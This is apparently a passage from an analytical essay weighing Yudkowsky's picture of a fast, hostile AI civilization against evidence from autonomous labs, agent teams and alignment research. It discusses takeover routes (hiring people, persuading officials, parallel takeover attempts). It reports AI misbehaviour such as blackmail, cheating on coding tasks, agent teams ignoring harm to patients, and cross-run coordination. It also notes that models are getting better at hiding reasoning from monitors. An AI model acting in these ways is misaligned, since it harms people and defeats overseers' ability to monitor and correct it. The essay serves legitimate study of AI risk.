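The model made progress on about one problem in eleven, mostly without a conversation or a laboratory. Earlier in the year, an AI had disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős. Mullainathan told reporters that this was real conceptual progress because the AI had introduced small new abstractions, although it had also drawn on ideas already in the literature. If we take "thinkism" to mean that machines can't discover things by thinking, mathematics is a large exception.

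Biology has moved more slowly. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) says that people can often check ideas in mathematics and physics without touching the physical world, while biologists need experiments that take time and money. OpenAI connected its GPT-5 model to an automated laboratory at the biotechnology firm Ginkgo Bioworks to improve a method of making proteins outside living cells. The model designed the experiments, robots ran them, and the model interpreted the results. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* reports a cost per gram 40% below the previous best and a 27% higher yield.

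The work took 36,000 experiments over six months, or about 200 a day, according to Research & Development World. A mind running at a million times human speed would experience those six months as half a million years. The task was also close to ideal for a machine, because the test protein glows and the robots could measure the light. OpenAI describes autonomous laboratories as a way to remove the bottleneck of repeated trials. They can run through nights and weekends and do the pipetting, but the reaction itself takes just as long.

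A defender of the op-ed can answer that GPT-5 needed 36,000 experiments because it isn't superhuman. A much better mind could spend a subjective century choosing each experiment, run many at once and learn more from each result. This is the best reply to Kelly, and it depends on a skill that researchers can measure.

*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested in September how well five AI agents could choose the next step in a research project. It took 20 decisions from the records of real drug-discovery and genomics projects and gave the agents the evidence available at the time. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely picked the right next one, even though one-sentence hints showed that they had the knowledge. The test was small, with 20 tasks and one run at each. It also treated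 the laboratory's actual decision as the correct answer, so an AI that had a better idea than the biologists would lose marks for it.

Published papers may also be a worse source of knowledge for an AI than they seem, because even an AI that had read all of them would have seen mostly experiments that worked. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (2026) introduces 100 tasks based on raw data, because everyday work involves failed experiments and ambiguous images that tests built on published figures may miss.

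AI companies do not seem to be relying on thought alone. Anthropic opened a biology laboratory in September 2026 (Deutscher, *Anthropic opens AI-powered biology research lab*, 2026). Robots elsewhere already run experiments around the clock, on problems from battery chemistry to cancer therapy, though graduate students fix them (Sisson, *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, 2026). Each such laboratory shortens the wait between an idea and its test, and gives an AI some of the physical capacity that the AI in the op-ed has to hire.

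### A number nobody has worked out

Nobody knows how many experiments molecular manufacturing would take or how long each would last. In the Epoch AI essay *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), JS Denain and Anson Ho complain about this kind of gap. They quote the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who expects a "fast-evolving AI civilization" to develop things like molecular nanotechnology within a year or two. Denain and Ho find it plausible that AIs will improve very quickly once they automate AI research. But they point out that the date of any invention also depends on how hard it is to make, which people have thought about far less.

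Denain and Ho propose picking one technology, defining it precisely, stating how many AIs there are, how fast they run and what equipment they control, and then estimating how long the technology would take. They know of one public attempt, Damon Binder's design for a solar power system that robots could build and that might double in size within weeks. Engineers have drawn up possible routes to nanotechnology, but without assumptions about AI. Denain and Ho don't predict that physical bottlenecks will hold, so their essay doesn't support Kelly. On their account, neither his "not much" nor Yudkowsky's quick escape is backed by a calculation.

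Mowshowitz remarked that the op-ed's argument doesn't depend on its details about DNA, and he is right about the central claim. Yudkowsky needs some route from computers to physical power, and the mail-order one is an example. An AI could also earn money, hire people, persuade officials or take over existing machines, none of which requires new chemistry. Kelly's objection barely applies to these routes. They fit less well with the quick end that Yudkowsky predicts, though, because an AI that works through people has to wait for them to respond.

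## Whether the AI would be a civilization, and whether it would be alien

If there are many copies of an AI, they can work in parallel, which partly makes up for the time each spends waiting for people. Copying a trained model takes a file transfer and enough spare chips to run it, and the copy has all the original's knowledge from the start, whereas a human scientist takes 25 years or more to raise and educate.

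In principle, speed is still more useful than having many copies, because a mind running a million times faster than a person could also do a million people's work by doing their tasks one after another. But running many copies is much easier than running one copy very fast, so the number of copies matters most if the op-ed's speed turns out to be unattainable. Yudkowsky compared "faster thought" with "more thought" ten years before the op-ed, in *New report: Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*.

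### Three versions of the picture

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Claude's developer, Anthropic, has a better-known phrase for the same idea. His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* summed up the AI he expected as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Each genius would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and could work on its own for weeks. The chips used to train the model could run millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The copies could work separately or collaborate as people do, perhaps with some groups specially trained for particular jobs.

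In January 2026, Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* repeated this definition and asked readers to picture 50 million geniuses. Its figures for speed don't quite agree. In one sentence, Amodei writes that AI systems can run "hundreds of times faster than humans", which is above the range in his definition, but that the country of geniuses could take only ten mental actions for each of ours.

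MIRI's *The Problem* (2025), written mainly by Rob Bensinger and reviewed by Yudkowsky and Soares, is an introduction to the danger from AI. It describes a small nation of brilliant human scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times human speed, the same cautious figure as in the supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. MIRI offers this as a minimum, because computers could be even faster and digital minds might have better thoughts and better ways of sharing them.

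| Picture | Number of minds | Speed | Time for a thousand years of sequential thought | Disposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien civilization (2023) | Not stated | Millions of times human speed | Under nine hours | Hostile, by assumption |
| Country of geniuses (2024) | Millions | 10 to 100 times | 10 to 100 years | Works on the tasks people give it |
| Small nation of scientists (2025) | Not stated | At least 10,000 times | Five weeks or less | Indifferent to people, unless developers learn to instil the right goals |

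Amodei's country is by far the slowest, but a million copies at ten times human speed would do as much thinking as ten million people, ten times as much as a single mind at a million times human speed. If the op-ed's civilization also had a million members, it would do the thinking of a trillion people, over a hundred times the world's population. Yudkowsky doesn't say how many chips that would take.

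Amodei thinks that having many AIs would help biology a lot. He estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of the field's progress, and many of these discoveries don't depend on one another. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, for 25 years before anyone saw that it could edit genes. A million extra readers would have a good chance of noticing an idea overlooked for that long, even if they read slowly.

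MIRI makes the bolder claim that its nation would add two hundred years of scientific progress every week. At 10,000 times human speed, a week would hold about 192 years of thinking, but progress also requires tests. MIRI concedes in the next paragraph that tests would slow the scientists down, much as a car a hundred times faster wouldn't let you shop a hundred times faster.

When the essay appeared on the forum LessWrong, a reader suggested quoting Amodei beside the line about the small nation. Another reader replied with the op-ed's sentence about the alien civilization, which is a year and a half older than Amodei's phrase, and added that *That Alien Message* was older still. The first reader wanted to name Amodei to show that AI companies are actually trying to build such a thing, not to credit him with the idea.

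One of the essay's contributors then explained why it doesn't name Amodei when it mentions the small nation, though it quotes him elsewhere on how soon dangerous AI might arrive. The contributor said that Amodei uses the picture to tell a story that suits him, and that MIRI wanted to tell a different one without turning its introduction into a rebuttal. The contributor warned that this reason was an afterthought and that the others might disagree. The contributor also complained that Amodei treats AI progress as if it stops once the geniuses arrive. Amodei describes what they might do for people over the following five to ten years, but says little about their building something much smarter than themselves.

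### Eleven days on Fermat's Last Theorem

AI agents, meaning models that use tools and work through long tasks on their own, already collaborate in large teams. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents took eleven days to put a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s, but nobody had previously put the complete proof into Lean. According to Anthropic, people occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but they wrote no mathematics, and their only line of Lean was the statement of the theorem.

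The agents wrote intermediate statements, checked one another's statements and proved them in parallel. DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University lab whose members helped build the project's platform, counts 29,500 intermediate theorems and 13 million lines of Lean. The platform keeps all the statements in one tree and tracks which depend on which, so agents can work on different branches at the same time. It also stores a plain-language description of each statement, which Anthropic says made it easier to find and reuse earlier results.

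The agents divided their labour and shared a store of knowledge, so they were a small civilization of sorts, but not an especially fast one. They wrote about six billion tokens, or 6,300 a second. Cannell loosely estimates that a person thinks at 10 tokens a second, which would make the agents equivalent to about 630 people working day and night. If there were sixty agents, each ran at around ten times human speed, and the rest of the gain came from having many of them.

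The task suited a team unusually well. Wiles had already found the proof, and the agents followed it closely. Lean rejects any faulty step, so no agent had to trust another's proofs. People had also designed the platform that coordinated their work. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that a mathematician with a five-year grant to do the same job said we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, but a great deal about what formalisation can now do.

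### Whether copies would act as one

Most teams have no checker as strict as Lean. In *AI organizations are more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (2026), Shen, Zhu and colleagues found that groups of agents could get more done than one agent but could also behave worse, even when developers had trained each member to behave well. In *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues looked for the cause.

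Researchers asked a team of nine agents, a manager and eight programmers all running on the same Claude model, to write a program that would decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to no more than $1,000 a patient. No program could do both, because treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so catching 95% of the cases in the test would have cost at least $1,445 a patient. The agents had to decide what to sacrifice, and the researchers compared the team's choice with that of a single agent doing the whole job.

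With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the lone agent's did. For the two weakest models, the gap was five points or less. But on the task of recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. Nobody could have predicted a team's behaviour from the model's general ability or from its result on the other task.

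Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, psychologists' term for each bystander leaving an emergency to the others. Agents in charge of one part of the program were less likely to test all of it. When they noticed that it would harm patients, they more often ignored the problem, explained it away or left it to another agent. Differences in testing, noticing and fixing accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, but they explained the misinformation results less well. Group chats and mutual review didn't reliably help. The best remedy was to appoint one agent as safety lead with authority to change any file, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements.

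Nine copies of a model did not behave like one larger copy. A civilization of copies might be clumsier than one would expect from its size, but that should not reassure people much, because in this case patients would have suffered from the clumsiness. The remedy also showed that ordinary management can get a team of copies working toward a common purpose again. All the models came from Anthropic, and none of the teams had been told to work against people, so we can't tell from the experiment whether hostile copies would keep cooperating with each other.

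That would depend on what the copies want. If they all want the same change in the world, it need not matter to them which copy brings it about. If each wants to keep itself running, they are rivals for chips, even though their weights are identical. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* gives some evidence of spontaneous cooperation. It says UK government testers saw instances of one Claude model coordinate across separate test runs.

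Human civilizations rarely act as one party either. Cortés defeated the Aztecs with the help of tens of thousands of their local enemies, and a divided civilization of AIs might likewise give people allies to bargain with. MIRI answers that an AI could prepare many takeover attempts at once and would need only one to work. This reduces the need for perfect teamwork, but factions with different goals could still obstruct each other. Such conflict would not arise if Yudkowsky means a single system with the abilities of a civilization, but the evidence from teams of copies would then be less relevant.

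### Raised on human text

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, also pictures AIs as a society of aliens. *Into the mist* (Clark, February 2026) treats Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, as a preview of the future internet, where people will walk in on "a hundred thousand aliens" who talk in unfamiliar languages and trade in currencies designed for machine minds. Clark's aliens are hard to understand but not necessarily enemies, whereas Yudkowsky's argument needs aliens whose values differ from ours.

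Yudkowsky had long held that human minds occupy a tiny corner of an enormous space of possible minds. He once wrote that two AI designs might resemble each other less than a person resembles a petunia. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Cannell replied that the size of the space doesn't matter, because developers train language models on text that people wrote rather than picking minds at random. Engineers routinely use a similar method, called distillation, in which they train one neural network to imitate another using the other's inputs and outputs. Cannell concluded that training on the internet partly distils human minds.

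As evidence, Cannell pointed out that language models were bad at multiplying large numbers and susceptible to flattery, as people are. He credited Quintin Pope, another critic of Yudkowsky, with already making the case against alien minds from the standpoint of deep learning. Cannell still called AI dangerous, because "we are dangerous".

After Yudkowsky's conversation with Lex Fridman, a LessWrong reader who thought the box exercise assumed the AI would be alien suggested replacing the prisoner with the mathematician John von Neumann, sped up and living in a world of ordinary humans. The reader doubted that even an army of von Neumanns would kill everyone. Von Neumann is an odd choice, since he reportedly favoured a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. But the reader is right that the box exercise illustrates a gap in speed and intelligence and gives no evidence of a gap in values.

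Yudkowsky had replied in the same conversation that text is only a shadow of the people who wrote it. He said an AI that learns to predict the next word may form a good idea of what humans are like inside, but being selected for prediction doesn't make it human. He compared it to an alien actress who may play a human perfectly and still want something else when the play is over.

The actress example shows that an AI could behave like a human and still have an alien mind, but not that it would have one. Cannell's evidence that models have human quirks shows only how they behave in situations like those in their training data. Yudkowsky is worried about a situation that no human author has been in, where the AI could take over the world.

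Yudkowsky and Soares also cite six cases of AI misbehavior as evidence of alien drives, including a Claude model that tried blackmail, another that cheated on coding tasks, and xAI's Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) answer that all six are distinctly human, since people blackmail, cheat and flatter, and Hitler was a person. The three have a stake in the answer because they run Mechanize, a company that wants AI to automate human work. They are right that the cases don't point specifically to alien drives, but the cases don't point specifically to human drives either, because a model could learn to cheat simply because cheating earned a reward.

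Amodei takes a position in between. He thinks models pick up many humanlike motivations, or "personas", from their training text, and that later training mostly selects among them. This makes him doubt that AIs will inevitably seek power. But the text includes a lot of science fiction about AIs that rebel, and he worries that a model could learn from that too.

### What Pachocki means by "alien"

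In September 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published an essay titled *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki 2026). He uses "alien" only once more, near the end, where he warns of "an alien intellect exceeding our own", but he explains what he means by it in the rest of the essay.

Yudkowsky calls AI alien partly because of how it is made. AI is "grown more than designed", he writes, because developers repeat a simple optimisation step using vast computing power and get a system that nobody can fully describe. He grants that it can simulate aspects of human behaviour, but he says that because it comes from such a different process, people can't assume that it holds human principles or will extend them to new situations as a person would.

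He gives an example from a security incident involving OpenAI's agents and the company Hugging Face. The agents followed a rule against manipulating people, but they took other actions that were out of scope and violated the spirit of what they had learned elsewhere. A human employee who understood why the rule existed would probably have seen that it applied more widely.

Pachocki also describes how training could weaken what a model got from human text. After learning from text, models practise hard tasks and are rewarded for success. He says enough of this practice can teach a model with well-meaning thoughts to distort them to suit its goal. Cannell's argument was about learning from text, so it applies less to models whose abilities come increasingly from practice.

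Models have so far been less alien in one useful way, because much of their reasoning is in words that people can read. OpenAI relies on this to catch bad intentions, and it doesn't train the reasoning directly, to avoid rewarding models for hiding them. Pachocki reports that the method is becoming less reliable because models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without putting it into words.

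Pachocki uses "alien" to describe a mind whose behaviour people can't yet predict from their knowledge of one another. The hostile civilization in Yudkowsky's op-ed also requires the claim that the AI's values will be fatal to us. Pachocki thinks developers can make progress on alignment, and says that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than an earlier model. He also believes that no lab has solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and he wants international coordination.

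### Pictures in place of arguments

Barnett and colleagues complain more broadly that Yudkowsky and Soares's book is closer to an extended metaphor than an argument, and that this makes it hard to find premises to test. The chapter on why AIs would have the wrong goals includes an 800-word dialogue between two aliens but, by their account, almost no experimental evidence.

Sympathetic readers have similar misgivings. The LessWrong post *Too Many Metaphors* is by a newcomer who listened to Yudkowsky debate the scientist Stephen Wolfram for four hours and found most of the content buried in comparisons, such as one between AIs and the European settlers of America. The newcomer's fellow students dismissed Yudkowsky partly because of such comparisons.

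The same post concedes the main point in Yudkowsky's defence, that he makes the argument elsewhere. His essays set out instrumental convergence and the orthogonality thesis (the claim that an AI can combine any level of intelligence with almost any goal), and the newcomer had found both convincing. *The Problem* also argues its case step by step and lists overreliance on analogies among common mistakes, although MIRI uses many analogies itself. One reader said that metaphors had made these unfamiliar ideas much easier to grasp. Another replied that the underlying arguments have weaknesses too, because they rest on doubtful assumptions about AI.

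The newcomer had tried explaining the danger plainly to their father, who agreed that powerful tools could be risky in the wrong hands but didn't see how they could end humanity. The analogy that helped was of people building a highway over an anthill, who don't hate the ants but just don't care about them. It explains indifference, which the op-ed covers with its line about atoms.
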